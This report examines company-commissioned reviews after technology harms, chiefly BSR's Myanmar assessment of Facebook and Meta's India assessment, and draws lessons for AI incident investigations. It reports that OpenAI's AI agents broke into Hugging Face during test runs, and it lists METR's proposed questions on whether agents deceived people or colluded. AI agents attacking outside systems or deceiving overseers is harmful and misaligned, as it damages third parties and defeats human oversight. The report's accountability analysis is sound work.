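# Company-commissioned assessments after technology harms, and what they imply for reviews of AI incidents

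## What is a company-commissioned post-incident assessment?

In a company-commissioned post-incident assessment, a company brings in outsiders to review a specific harm or failure at the company, on terms it agrees to. In 2018 Facebook published a study of its effect on human rights in Myanmar, which it had commissioned from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a business network and consultancy, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). In the summer of 2026 OpenAI brought in researchers from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It did so after its AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves, over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

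The company could have refused either review, although the work involved had little in common. One review looked at a whole country and the other at a few days of computer activity.

### What sets it apart

After a failure, a company's engineers and managers usually write an internal post-mortem explaining what went wrong. They know the systems best, but they are judging their own and their colleagues' work. OpenAI also wrote its own report on the Hugging Face incident, drawing partly on METR's findings.

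A routine audit also brings in outsiders, but on a schedule or as a standing arrangement, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Some recent reviews at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are similar to routine audits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, commented on one section of Anthropic's report on its own risks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Neither reviewed a particular incident, but both are useful evidence about the terms that companies set, because Anthropic had power over both texts.

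Pre-release tests assess what a model might do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three uses for them: confirming the developer's own results, trying other methods (including attacks on the safeguards), and supplying expertise the developer lacks. These tests can miss a lot. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and twelve days later that model was among those in the test runs that led to the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, since it is trying to become an embedded evaluator (an outside reviewer who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff). Still,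 another model in the attack was an unreleased prototype, so a test tied to its release would have come too late.

Finally, courts, regulators and parliamentary committees conduct public investigations. These bodies either do not need the company's consent to begin or answer to the public rather than to the company. Many can also compel people to testify and hand over documents, whereas a commissioned reviewer can only ask them to.

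Whether a review is company-commissioned does not depend on who pays for it. METR says in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it took no fee from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. It takes no funding from any AI company. Defining "commissioned" as "paid for" would put METR's review in the same class as a court's, even though OpenAI invited METR, set the dates it could examine and had the right to redact the text. Conversely, a regulator may order a review and charge the company for it, but that review is not commissioned in the sense used here.

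### How a commission runs

A company usually announces a review after a harm has become public and victims, journalists, legislators or its own staff want to know what happened. The company decides whether to hold a review and when.

The company then picks the reviewer. It has many firms to choose from for a human rights study or a legal inquiry, but few for an AI incident. The Frontier Model Forum describes the field of outside assessors as nascent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what Anthropic thinks evaluators need, including expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself decides who meets them.

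Next, the two sides agree terms of reference, which set the questions, period, products and evidence that the reviewer may examine. This is probably where a company gets the most influence with the least visible effort, because questions left out of the scope don't appear in the findings. OpenAI, for example, kept its own plans for fixing the problem outside METR's scope. The terms also settle who will have power over the final text.

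A reviewer without legal powers sees what the company chooses to show: documents, interviews, logs and, for AI incidents, transcripts (the record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs). The reviewer can't easily tell what is missing. But access can grow during the review. OpenAI first planned for METR's team to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, once to fill gaps in the data that the team had pointed out.

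The reviewer then writes a draft, which the company reads before publication. Some of the company's comments will be harmless or even necessary, since staff can catch factual errors and details that would help an attacker. Other comments affect how the report reads. After OpenAI's feedback, METR made corrections as well as edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone".

A company may hold any of three powers over a report's publication. A redaction right lets it remove material, a publication veto lets it block the report entirely, and editorial control, the strongest, lets it decide the wording and conclusions. Anthropic held the first two over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but used neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Even an unused veto can influence a report, because the reviewers know about it while they write. Anthropic did redact METR's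 assessment of its research, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that the redactions existed.

The company then publishes a response, choosing which recommendations to accept and how to word its promises. Follow-up comes last and is the step most likely to be skipped. The reviewer's access has normally ended by then, so unless the terms of reference provide for a return visit, outsiders rely mainly on the company's own account of what it did.

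### The main types

The steps are much the same whoever does the work. The reviewer's training makes the difference to what they are likely to find.

| Type | Usual reviewer | Good at |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment (HRIA) | Human rights consultancy | Identifying who outside the company suffered harm, and ranking the harms |
| Civil rights audit | Civil rights lawyers or advocates | Showing how policies and products treat groups that face discrimination |
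| Law-firm investigation | Outside lawyers | Establishing who knew what, and when, from emails and interviews |
| Technical root-cause review | Engineers or a security firm | Tracing a failure back to the faults that allowed it |
| AI incident investigation | AI evaluator | Reconstructing what an agent did and how it reasoned |

The AI incident investigation is the newest of these, and nobody has settled what it should contain. METR published a proposal on July 28, 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first examine the misbehaviour itself: which models took part, what safeguards were running, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs rewarded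 this behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address that.

To answer such questions, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Its own work at OpenAI was a narrower investigation, with six days on the premises.

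### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of companies

HRIAs are based on an international standard, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles set out what companies owe people whose human rights they affect. They are not a law, and the responsibility they describe is separate from legal liability.

Their core is "human rights due diligence", a continuing process in which a company assesses its actual and potential effects on people, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action works, and tells outsiders about it. The HRIA is the assessment at the start. The process has to cover risks to the people affected, whereas ordinary corporate risk management deals with risks to the business. Assessors should consult those people directly or, where they cannot, consult independent experts such as human rights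 defenders. A company that only commissions and publishes an HRIA has not completed the process, because it still has to act on the findings and track whether the action works.

When a company cannot deal with every harm at once, it should begin with the most severe. Under the Principles, severity depends on scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is how grave the harm is. Scope is how many people it affects, though elsewhere in this report the word refers to a reviewer's remit. Irremediable character is the extent to which victims cannot be restored to their previous position. A killing is severe even if there is only one victim, and a lesser harm may be severe because it reaches millions of people.

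What the company must then do depends on its part in the harm. A factory that poisons a river has caused the harm, so it has to stop and help provide a remedy. A social network whose recommendations spread calls for violence may have contributed to harm that other people commit. If so, it has to end its contribution, use whatever leverage it has over those people, and take part in the remedy. If a phone maker's distant supplier employs children without any encouragement from the phone maker, the phone maker is only linked to the harm through a business relationship. It should use its leverage over the supplier, and consider ending the relationship if it has none, but it does not have to provide the remedy itself.

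The company behind a technology platform has a duty to provide remedy if a reviewer finds that it "contributed" to the harm, but not if the reviewer finds only that it was linked to the harm. Remedy can mean an apology, compensation, restitution or a guarantee that the harm will not recur.

The Principles set weaker requirements for publication. Companies whose work carries risks of severe harm should report formally, with enough information for others to evaluate their response, but they may protect legitimate commercial secrets. Members of the Global Network Initiative, which sets principles on free expression and privacy for technology companies, likewise have no duty to publish their assessments in full.

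### Why companies commission reviews

One reason companies commission these assessments is to learn from them. Outsiders have no past decisions of their own to defend, and they may know how similar failures went elsewhere. OpenAI gave METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered METR's questions during a busy period, which is hard to explain if OpenAI wanted only an endorsement.

Another is trust. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can see the material and report their reasoned conclusions. This is a good argument where the need for secrecy is real, but readers have to trust the reviewer instead of judging the evidence themselves.

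Companies may also commission an assessment to help defend themselves against legal claims. According to the UN's commentary, due diligence should help a company show that it took every reasonable step, although the company should not assume that this will fully absolve it. Hiring a law firm can add legal privilege, which lets a client keep communications with lawyers, and some work done for those lawyers, out of court and out of public view. Executives may look harder for problems if their findings won't become evidence for the other side, but they may also use privilege to hide those findings.

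Critics suspect that companies commission these assessments to delay scrutiny, but no company admits to this, so direct evidence is hard to find. While a review is running, executives can cite it as a reason not to answer questions, and the press may have moved on by the time it is published. Careful work is also slow, so an honest review and a stalling one can look identical for months. This is a good reason to want a publication date in the terms of reference.

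### From accountability to four tests

Motives are hard to observe, so it makes more sense to judge the arrangement. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, provides a way to do this. Bovens was writing about the European Union, so applying the account to private companies extends it beyond its original subject.

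Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The obligation can be self-imposed, as in Bovens's example of voluntary audits, so a commissioned review could qualify. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, but if none are possible, the actor is engaged only in the "non-committal provision of information". Bovens also considers transparency insufficient on its own, because publishing a document does not necessarily put it before anyone whose job is to scrutinise it.

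In a looser sense, accountability is a good quality that an organisation has or lacks. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue. A company that says it wants to be accountable is claiming this virtue, even if there is no mechanism for anyone to hold it to account.

On its own, a commissioned assessment usually falls short of the definition, because neither the reviewer nor the public can do everything a forum must. The reviewer can ask questions and may pass judgement, but cannot impose consequences. The public can impose informal consequences, but it cannot question the company and sees only the unredacted text. The assessment may still inform a forum that meets the definition, as ombudsmen expose failures and leave parliament to apply pressure. Five weeks after METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave evidence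 about it to a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The senators could question Painter and can propose laws, but Painter represented the reviewer, not OpenAI.

Bovens also warns that an arrangement can serve one purpose of accountability well and another badly. A company might learn a great deal from a review it commissions without the public gaining any more control over the company.

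Each part of the definition yields a test. The first is who set the scope, because an actor has to explain its conduct and the scope determines which conduct is open to question. The second is disclosure, meaning what the company released and what it removed, because a forum cannot judge what it has not seen. The third is follow-through, because consequences have to be possible and this is the closest thing to a consequence in a commissioned review. Follow-through means what the company did about the recommendations, rather than what it promised.

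The remaining test concerns the reviewer's interests. Everyone else relies on the reviewer to do the questioning and judging, but a reviewer who reaches a harsh verdict may lose fees, access or the next invitation. Refusing payment does not remove the problem. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it was aware it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions.

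## What did Facebook's Myanmar assessment examine, and what came of it?

On 25 August 2017 an armed group of Rohingya, a Muslim minority in western Myanmar, attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing twelve members of the security forces. Within hours the army began what it called "clearance operations" against the entire Rohingya population. Soldiers burned villages, shot people running away, and raped women and girls on a massive scale. By mid-August 2018 nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. These facts come from the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018). The mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative.

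About 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook at the time, roughly everyone with internet access. They included the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, who posted at the height of the operations that the "Bengali problem" (the authorities call the Rohingya Bengalis) was an "unfinished job". The UN mission later cited the post as a sign of genocidal intent.

### What the UN mission said about Facebook

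According to Time, the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said in March 2018, before the final report was ready, that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict and that in Myanmar, social media meant Facebook.

The mission was more careful in its August report. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective", although it said the response had improved in recent months. It did not conclude how much violence Facebook posts had led to, and said the question needed an independent and thorough examination. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide hate speech figures specific to Myanmar, since nobody could judge the company's response without them.

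The mission was also cautious about genocide. It found enough information to justify investigating and prosecuting senior officers, but left a court to decide whether they were guilty.

On the day the report came out, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018), a post on an international law blog. That month it removed 18 accounts and 52 pages in Myanmar, and banned 20 people and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing.

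### How BSR carried out the assessment

By then BSR was three months into its work, which ran from May to September 2018. The most detailed critique of that work is *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (2021), which Mark Latonero, a researcher on technology and human rights, and Aaina Agarwal, a human rights lawyer, wrote for Harvard's Carr Center. The paper states that Facebook commissioned BSR after the UN had found genocide, but that is impossible given the dates. The pressure on Facebook came earlier, from Darusman's remarks in March and from an open letter that Myanmar civil society groups sent to Mark Zuckerberg in April.

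According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), Facebook paid for the study and BSR kept editorial control. BSR read company documents, interviewed Facebook employees and visited Myanmar twice, once to join dialogues that Facebook managed and once independently. It consulted about 60 people there, including human rights defenders, digital rights activists, technology start-ups, government representatives and foreign investors, and kept their names confidential for safety. BSR recorded no trip to Bangladesh, where most people who had fled the violence were living, but said it had interviewed some people outside Myanmar.

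BSR then ranked the harms using the three measures of severity in the UN Guiding Principles, along with how likely each harm was over the next five years, how closely Facebook was connected to it, and how much leverage Facebook had. Facebook reviewed and commented on the work before BSR finished the report.

BSR acknowledged that it had not conducted an audit or a fact-finding mission on abuses in Myanmar, and had not examined all of Facebook's data and records. It read many of Facebook's policies, but whether the company had put them into practice fully or effectively was "outside our scope of work". This was a large omission, because critics had complained for years about how Facebook applied its policies.

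### What BSR found and recommended

BSR credited Facebook with opening up public debate in Myanmar after decades of censorship. Users could organise protests and complain about government services in new ways. But "bad actors" were using the platform to spread hate speech, incite violence and coordinate harm. Activists, women and minorities were censoring themselves as a result.

Much of the report describes conditions in Myanmar. One interviewee told BSR that "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." The country's laws were vague, and the authorities used them to jail critics. Millions of people had come online within a few years, and many could not tell news from rumour. Phone shops set up Facebook accounts for customers and sometimes kept the passwords, which a few owners used for extortion.

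The local people consulted mostly did not object to Facebook's content rules, but they wanted the company to enforce them, with Burmese staff who understood the country. Civil society groups were reporting so many violations that one interviewee felt Facebook had "outsourced the job to us". Most of those consulted also worried more about violence than about Facebook removing too much content, because they lived closer to the danger.

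BSR made 29 recommendations in five groups. When Facebook published the report on 5 November 2018, it replied to each group in a post by a product policy manager, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018).

| Group | Number | Examples | Facebook's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 4 | A stand-alone human rights policy; regular public updates | "Looking into" a policy; hiring specialists |
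| Enforcing the content rules | 8 | A team with local knowledge; a stricter line on misinformation that could lead to violence | 99 Myanmar-language reviewers at work; misinformation rule changed |
| Engagement and transparency | 5 | Enforcement figures for Myanmar; evidence for international investigators | Some figures released; data preserved |
| Systemwide change | 7 | Legal reform; digital literacy; a standard Burmese font encoding | Old encoding withdrawn as an option for new users; literacy pilot with libraries |
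| Future risks and opportunities | 5 | A plan for the 2020 election; new products for the digital economy | Existing Myanmar teams to tackle abuse before the election; programmes for small businesses |

Seven of the 29 recommendations begin with "Continue", so they endorse work that Facebook had already started. A few would also have helped Facebook grow, such as bringing its marketplace and digital payments to Myanmar. BSR based these on the right to a decent standard of living, but they look odd in a study that followed mass killings.

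### Did BSR examine Facebook's past conduct?

Two days after the report was published, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek noted in *Facebook's Role in Myanmar* (2018) that the press had largely treated it as an admission of guilt, but found it much gentler. Another post, *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* on the law blog Opinio Juris, dismissed it as "anodyne". Under the Guiding Principles a company should "identify and assess" its effects on people, but BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" them. According to the post, replacing "assess" with "prioritize" was a way to avoid assessing the harm already done.

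The report's contents support the charge better than its wording, which proves little alone because BSR also promised to reach conclusions about the effects. BSR wrote that its findings and recommendations "are focused on the future, rather than the past". Each table of harms lists what "might happen in the future", so hate speech appears as something that "may be posted" and missed. BSR added that such things had happened and were still happening, but mainly to show that they were likely to happen again. The report does not say which warnings Facebook had received, who had read them or why Facebook did so little in response.

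Latonero and Agarwal describe civil society leaders travelling to Facebook's headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017 to explain how people were using the platform to foment violence. The leaders compared this with the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda. BSR noted that local groups had been raising concerns since 2012, and advised Facebook "not to become too defensive" about its efforts in those years.

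On the day of publication, BSR defended its choice in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), saying that it did not want to repeat what was already known and had found it essential to look forward. This is a fair reason for not retelling Myanmar's history, which UN investigators and others had covered, but a poor one for leaving out Facebook's own decisions. Those were not public, and BSR was one of the few outsiders who could ask about them.

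Looking ahead did have some value. BSR told Facebook to prepare for several political futures, including one in which the army tried to increase its power, and the army seized power in February 2021.

Latonero and Agarwal also complain that BSR ignored decades of persecution of the Rohingya. This is almost right, since the word "Rohingya" appears only twice in the body of the report, once in a clause about minorities whom the state denies citizenship and once in a summary of the UN mission's findings. The table on discrimination lists women, children, ethnic minorities and political activists as the groups at greatest risk, without naming the Rohingya. Under the Guiding Principles a company should deal with the most severe harms first, so it is hard to see why BSR did not make the Rohingya its main focus.

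### Did it examine the ranking algorithm?

An algorithm selects and orders the posts that each user sees in Facebook's News Feed. Latonero and Agarwal explain that it favours posts it predicts will hold people's attention and draw likes, comments and shares. This helps Facebook sell advertising, but it can also show more people sensational falsehoods. If that happened in Myanmar, Facebook was distributing hateful posts as well as failing to delete them.

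BSR described News Feed in one sentence, as an "algorithmically ranked series of stories". It mentioned that Facebook made misinformation less prominent there, and passed on suggestions for promoting content that brings communities together. It did not examine whether ranking had spread hate speech. It came closest when it recommended that Facebook use its own data to research how hate speech spread in Myanmar, and act on the results. Douek noted this gap at the time, and pointed out that a former head of News Feed had already acknowledged that the company's incentives could help spread hatred and propaganda.

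So the critics are right about the report but slightly too hard on Facebook's response, which Latonero and Agarwal say showed no rethinking of its AI systems. Warofka announced that Facebook would reduce the distribution of violent or dehumanising comments while staff reviewed them, and that it planned to do the same for "spammy or sensational" posts. These measures concerned how content spread, but Facebook did not say whether its ordinary ranking had made matters worse, and BSR's report gave it no reason to do so.

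Latonero and Agarwal draw several lessons for assessing AI systems. Assessment teams need computer scientists as well as human rights specialists, because a team that cannot analyse an algorithm can't recommend changes to it. Assessors should also study the business model, and they should check results for small groups, since an average can hide a large harm to a minority. Finally, a company should make a baseline assessment before it enters a country and repeat it as the system changes, because for the Rohingya, an assessment after the violence was "far too little and too late".

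### Causation and remedy

Under the Guiding Principles, BSR classed Facebook as "linked" to the violence, not as having caused or contributed to it, reasoning that users did the harm by breaking Facebook's rules. Opinio Juris wrongly claimed that BSR had not tried to address this category. Latonero and Agarwal also wrongly wrote that BSR had cleared Facebook of contributing to any harm. BSR found that Facebook contributes to violations of free expression when it removes posts by mistake.

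BSR held Facebook more responsible for deleting a harmless post than for leaving up a call to violence, which is a strange result. There is some logic to it, because Facebook deletes the post itself while someone else writes the call to violence. But it depends on treating Facebook as a passive host, an assumption BSR did not test in its few lines on attribution. If the ranking algorithm amplified calls for violence, or if executives ignored years of specific warnings, the case that Facebook "contributed" to the harm becomes much stronger.

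John Ruggie, who drew up the Guiding Principles, addressed the question ten days after the report appeared. In a comment that Latonero and Agarwal quote, he accepted that a company might unwittingly get even very serious cases wrong once or twice. But if it persistently refused to make substantial changes, he said, the conclusion that it had contributed to the harm became "inescapable".

BSR noted that nobody fully understood how posts on Facebook related to violence offline. The UN mission had said much the same, so this was reasonable. But the mission concluded that someone should find out, whereas BSR warned that Facebook's link to abuses in Myanmar "should not be overestimated". That warning was one-sided, because the same uncertainty meant the link could also be underestimated.

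BSR found only a link between Facebook and the harm, so it said it was not recommending that Facebook itself provide remedy. It suggested that the company help victims learn about any remedies others might offer, and cooperate with investigators. In the assessment's tables, the main remedy for victims of hate speech is promptly removing the post, although BSR acknowledged that someone might already have been hurt by then.

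### What Facebook did afterwards

Warofka wrote that BSR "concludes that, prior to this year, we weren't doing enough" to prevent abuse of the platform. Meta, Facebook's parent company, repeats this in its *Impact Assessment for Myanmar*. BSR's report mostly attributes that view to the people BSR interviewed and to Facebook. Facebook therefore admitted more than BSR had found, which helps explain why journalists read the report as a confession.

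Facebook's enforcement in Myanmar did improve. In the third quarter of 2018, it acted against about 64,000 pieces of hate speech there and found 63 percent of them before anyone reported them, up from 13 percent at the end of 2017. But the percentage covers only the posts that Facebook caught, so it doesn't show how many it missed. BSR also deserves little of the credit, since Facebook had changed its misinformation rule in July and by August had announced its target of 100 reviewers, before BSR finished.

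The governance changes came later and are easier to connect with the report. Facebook created the post of human rights director in 2019, after BSR's assessment, according to Opinio Juris' *On Facebook's Commitment to Human Rights, and the Right to a Remedy* (2021). It released a corporate human rights policy in March 2021, more than two years after BSR had recommended one. Hakim's *Do Not Trust Facebook to Enforce Human Rights* (2021) criticized the policy, noting that it came eight years after the company learned that people were using its platform to spread hatred in Myanmar. Facebook also commissioned assessments for Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Cambodia, and later for India.

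BSR had asked Facebook to preserve evidence and cooperate fully with international investigators. In August 2020 Facebook announced that it had begun giving data from 2018 to the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence of serious crimes for use in court. The mechanism's own study, *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), analyses both the content of hate speech on the platform and the networks behind it. Six years earlier, BSR had recommended that Facebook do this kind of research.

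The Gambia had a harder time getting evidence. It brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019, and in 2020 it asked a US court to make Facebook hand over material from accounts the company had removed. Facebook argued that a US privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, barred it from releasing users' communications. A magistrate judge ordered disclosure in September 2021, but a district judge set aside part of that order in December. Facebook may have been right about the law, but it cooperated less than a reader of BSR's report would have expected.

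Hate speech persists in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes a year of monitoring on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. The group identified 612 posts containing hate speech serious enough to act on, and assessed 232 from Facebook. These counts don't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk since 2018.

### The claims for compensation

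In 2022, Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* examined whether Facebook's own systems had spread the hatred, a question BSR had passed over. Amnesty drew partly on internal documents that a former employee had leaked. It concluded that Facebook's algorithms had amplified anti-Rohingya content, and that Meta had contributed to the harm and owed the Rohingya a remedy. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation and lacked the inside access BSR had, so its conclusion needs the same scrutiny as BSR's.

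In December 2021, a group of Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for more than $150 billion, and a federal judge later dismissed the case. US law gives platforms broad protection from liability for what their users post, which makes such claims difficult regardless of what the Guiding Principles require. If Facebook's own reviewer had found that the company "contributed" to the harm, that legal obstacle would have remained, but Facebook would have had a published reason to provide remedy voluntarily.

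### What BSR and the UN mission could each establish

The UN mission knew far more about the violence. It interviewed 875 victims and eyewitnesses and studied satellite images. Its stated standard of proof was that the evidence had to let an ordinarily prudent person reasonably conclude that an event had occurred. It could name commanders whom it thought prosecutors should investigate. But Myanmar refused to let it in, and Facebook did not give it the figures it wanted.

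BSR could enter Myanmar and question Facebook's staff, but it had no stated standard of proof and relied on the company to provide accurate and complete information. Its assessment was strongest on practical detail. For example, BSR learned that users in Myanmar tend to copy and paste posts instead of pressing "share", and that reviewers needed to see whole comment threads to understand a single comment.

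In August 2018, the UN fact-finding mission called for an investigation into how far Facebook had fuelled the violence. BSR's report, which Facebook published ten weeks later, was not that investigation. An investigator would have needed the mission's witnesses as well as Facebook's ranking data and internal messages, and neither the mission nor BSR had both.

### How it does on the four tests

The assessment fails because its scope, whoever chose it, excluded Facebook's past conduct and its most important algorithm. BSR presents the focus on the future as its own decision, and it may have been. But Facebook commissioned the work and agreed to a remit that left out how well it had enforced its rules, and neither side published the terms of reference.

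Facebook handled disclosure well by publishing BSR's whole report without redactions, which the Global Network Initiative did not require of its members. This let outsiders check BSR's reasoning. The timing was less admirable, since Facebook released the report on the evening before the US midterm elections. Latonero and Agarwal found that the link to the report had stopped working by December 2020.

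Facebook only partly followed the recommendations. It hired reviewers, adopted a human rights policy and gave evidence to the UN mechanism. Outsiders know this mostly from the company, because BSR's assignment did not include a follow-up review. The recommendations included little that would have threatened the business, so following them fully would not have addressed the critics' main complaint.

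The **reviewer's interests** are a reason for caution, though not proof of bias. BSR is a network of more than 250 member companies that carries out such assessments for clients. It recommended that Facebook commission more of them, and Facebook later hired it again to review the company's conduct in Israel and Palestine. A wish to keep a client could explain why BSR treated Facebook's responsibility gently. Another possible explanation is that BSR used a method built for factories and mines and lacked the expertise to analyse an algorithm. Facebook was also willing to admit more than BSR had found, which counts against the idea that the company dictated the conclusions.

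## How does control over the scope shape what is found?

BSR told its readers that it had not examined how well Facebook enforced its rules in Myanmar. Such limits are often harder to spot, because a company can set them in several parts of the scope: the period under review, the questions, the products or units covered, the standard of judgment and the sources of evidence. Narrowing any one of these can keep a reviewer away from a problem, even if the other four are broad.

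### The five parts of a scope

The period a review covers determines which events it includes. If that period begins on the day of a scandal, the reviewer won't find any warnings that managers ignored a year earlier. BSR's Myanmar assessment looked mainly to the future, and after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine.

The choice of questions matters just as much. If an army stores intercepted phone calls on a company's servers and uses them to choose targets, a reviewer could ask whether the company's software aimed the weapons, or whether the army broke the company's terms of service. On the same facts, the answer could be no to the first question and yes to the second.

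A company also chooses which products or units the assessors examine. It might include one app out of several, one foreign subsidiary or one customer's account. The report then leaves out problems elsewhere in the business, even if they have the same cause.

Reviewers also need a standard to judge the conduct against. It might be a law, the UN Guiding Principles or the company's own policy. The policy is the most comfortable choice for the company because the company wrote it. The standard includes definitions, and a reviewer who uses a narrower definition of hate speech will count less of it in the same set of posts.

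Finally, the sources of evidence limit what reviewers can check. If they interview only employees, they learn what employees know and are willing to tell them. Reviewers might find evidence that contradicts the employees' accounts if they also have access to logs, customer data or victims.

A careful reviewer can answer a narrow question accurately and still leave the public with a false belief. Suppose lawyers check whether a firm's Paris office paid bribes in 2024 and find no evidence that it did. The firm truthfully announces that an independent review found no evidence of bribery, and newspapers report that lawyers have cleared it, although nobody has looked at the Rome office or at 2023. If the lawyers had found a bribe in Paris, the narrow scope would have mattered much less, because the bribe would be real whatever happened in Rome. So a scope deserves the closest reading when reviewers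 report finding nothing.

### Meta's India assessment

In 2019 civil society groups criticised how Facebook moderated content in India, Meta's largest market. Late that year the company commissioned a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) from Foley Hoag, a US law firm with a human rights practice. According to Meta, the lawyers began in March 2020 and stopped gathering material on June 30, 2021, and the pandemic hampered their work. They interviewed 40 civil society representatives, academics and journalists, surveyed more than 2,000 people, and read Facebook's content policies and some of the content.

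A more serious allegation surfaced during the assessment. According to TIME, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's most senior executive in India, had intervened to prevent the removal of accounts belonging to members of the ruling Hindu nationalist party, some of whom had called for violence against Muslims. Das resigned in October 2020. Critics suspected that Facebook was being lenient with the party to protect its access to the Indian market. The alleged intervention would have been a deliberate decision, not a result of having too few staff.

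In *Facebook Is Stifling Independent Report on Its Impact in India* (November 2021), the Journal reported that rights groups that had given the lawyers evidence said Facebook's human rights team had narrowed the draft's scope and was delaying it. "They are trying to kill it," said Ratik Asokan of India Civil Watch International, who complained of technical objections such as changes to the definition of hate speech. The groups were not writing the report, so they may have mistaken ordinary comments on a draft for obstruction. Still, a company that disputes a definition after reading a draft can see which findings the new definition would remove.

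In APC's letter *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022), 21 organisations asked Meta to publish the whole assessment. Miranda Sissons, Meta's director of human rights policy, replied that the company wanted such assessments to be thorough. According to The Express Tribune, Gare Smith, a partner at Foley Hoag, said that these projects were complex in a country as large and diverse as India.

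In July 2022 Meta published four pages about the assessment in its first annual human rights report. Meta listed risks "caused by third parties", such as people who incite violence, and mentioned the difficulty of enforcing its rules across many languages. It named the subject areas of Foley Hoag's recommendations but disclosed none of the recommendations themselves. Meta wrote that civil society groups had made several allegations of bias, and that the assessors "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed".

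That question could have changed Meta's responsibilities more than any other. Unlike third-party users who post calls for violence, executives who protect those users' accounts are part of the company. Evidence of bias would therefore have made it much harder for Meta to claim it was only "linked" to the harm and had no duty to provide remedy.

Meta may have excluded the question, or Foley Hoag may have decided that interviews and a survey could not settle it. That decision would have been reasonable, because proving bias takes internal messages and records of what moderators chose to leave up. Human Rights Watch complained in *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022) that Meta had given no explanation.

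Some of the people who had helped the lawyers were angry about Meta's four-page summary. Ritumbra Manuvie, a legal scholar whom Foley Hoag had interviewed, told TIME it was a "cover up". Manuvie had told the lawyers that Facebook gave momentum to fringe groups that hunted down interfaith couples and exposed their personal details, but the summary does not mention this. In a Reuters story carried by Dawn (2022), Asokan accused Meta of trying to "whitewash" the findings. Access Now's *Meta must disclose India’s Human Rights Impact Assessment* contrasted the four pages with the 62 Meta had released on Myanmar, and with the summaries for other Asian countries, which had included recommendations.

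Meta responded that it had produced a summary, on the advice of human rights experts, to reduce security risks. It told Human Rights Watch it had no plans to publish anything further. It also attached a disclaimer that publishing the summary did not mean accepting any of Foley Hoag's findings or its methods.

ARTICLE 19's *Meta*, a response from a free-expression organisation, accepted that staff safety matters but argued that Meta could redact the dangerous details and release the rest. This seems right. In any case, security might justify withholding findings about bias, but it doesn't explain why nobody investigated the question. ARTICLE 19 also asked Meta to publish its terms of engagement with outside reviewers, which might have shown who excluded the question.

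In 2023 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal to commission a new assessment of the bias allegations. The board recommended voting against it, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Proposal calling for accountability in India at Meta's AGM* (2023). The proposal received 4.61 percent of the votes, according to PRI's *Assessing Allegations of Biased Operations in India at Meta*. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the figure is a poor guide to what other investors thought.

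### Microsoft and AnyVision

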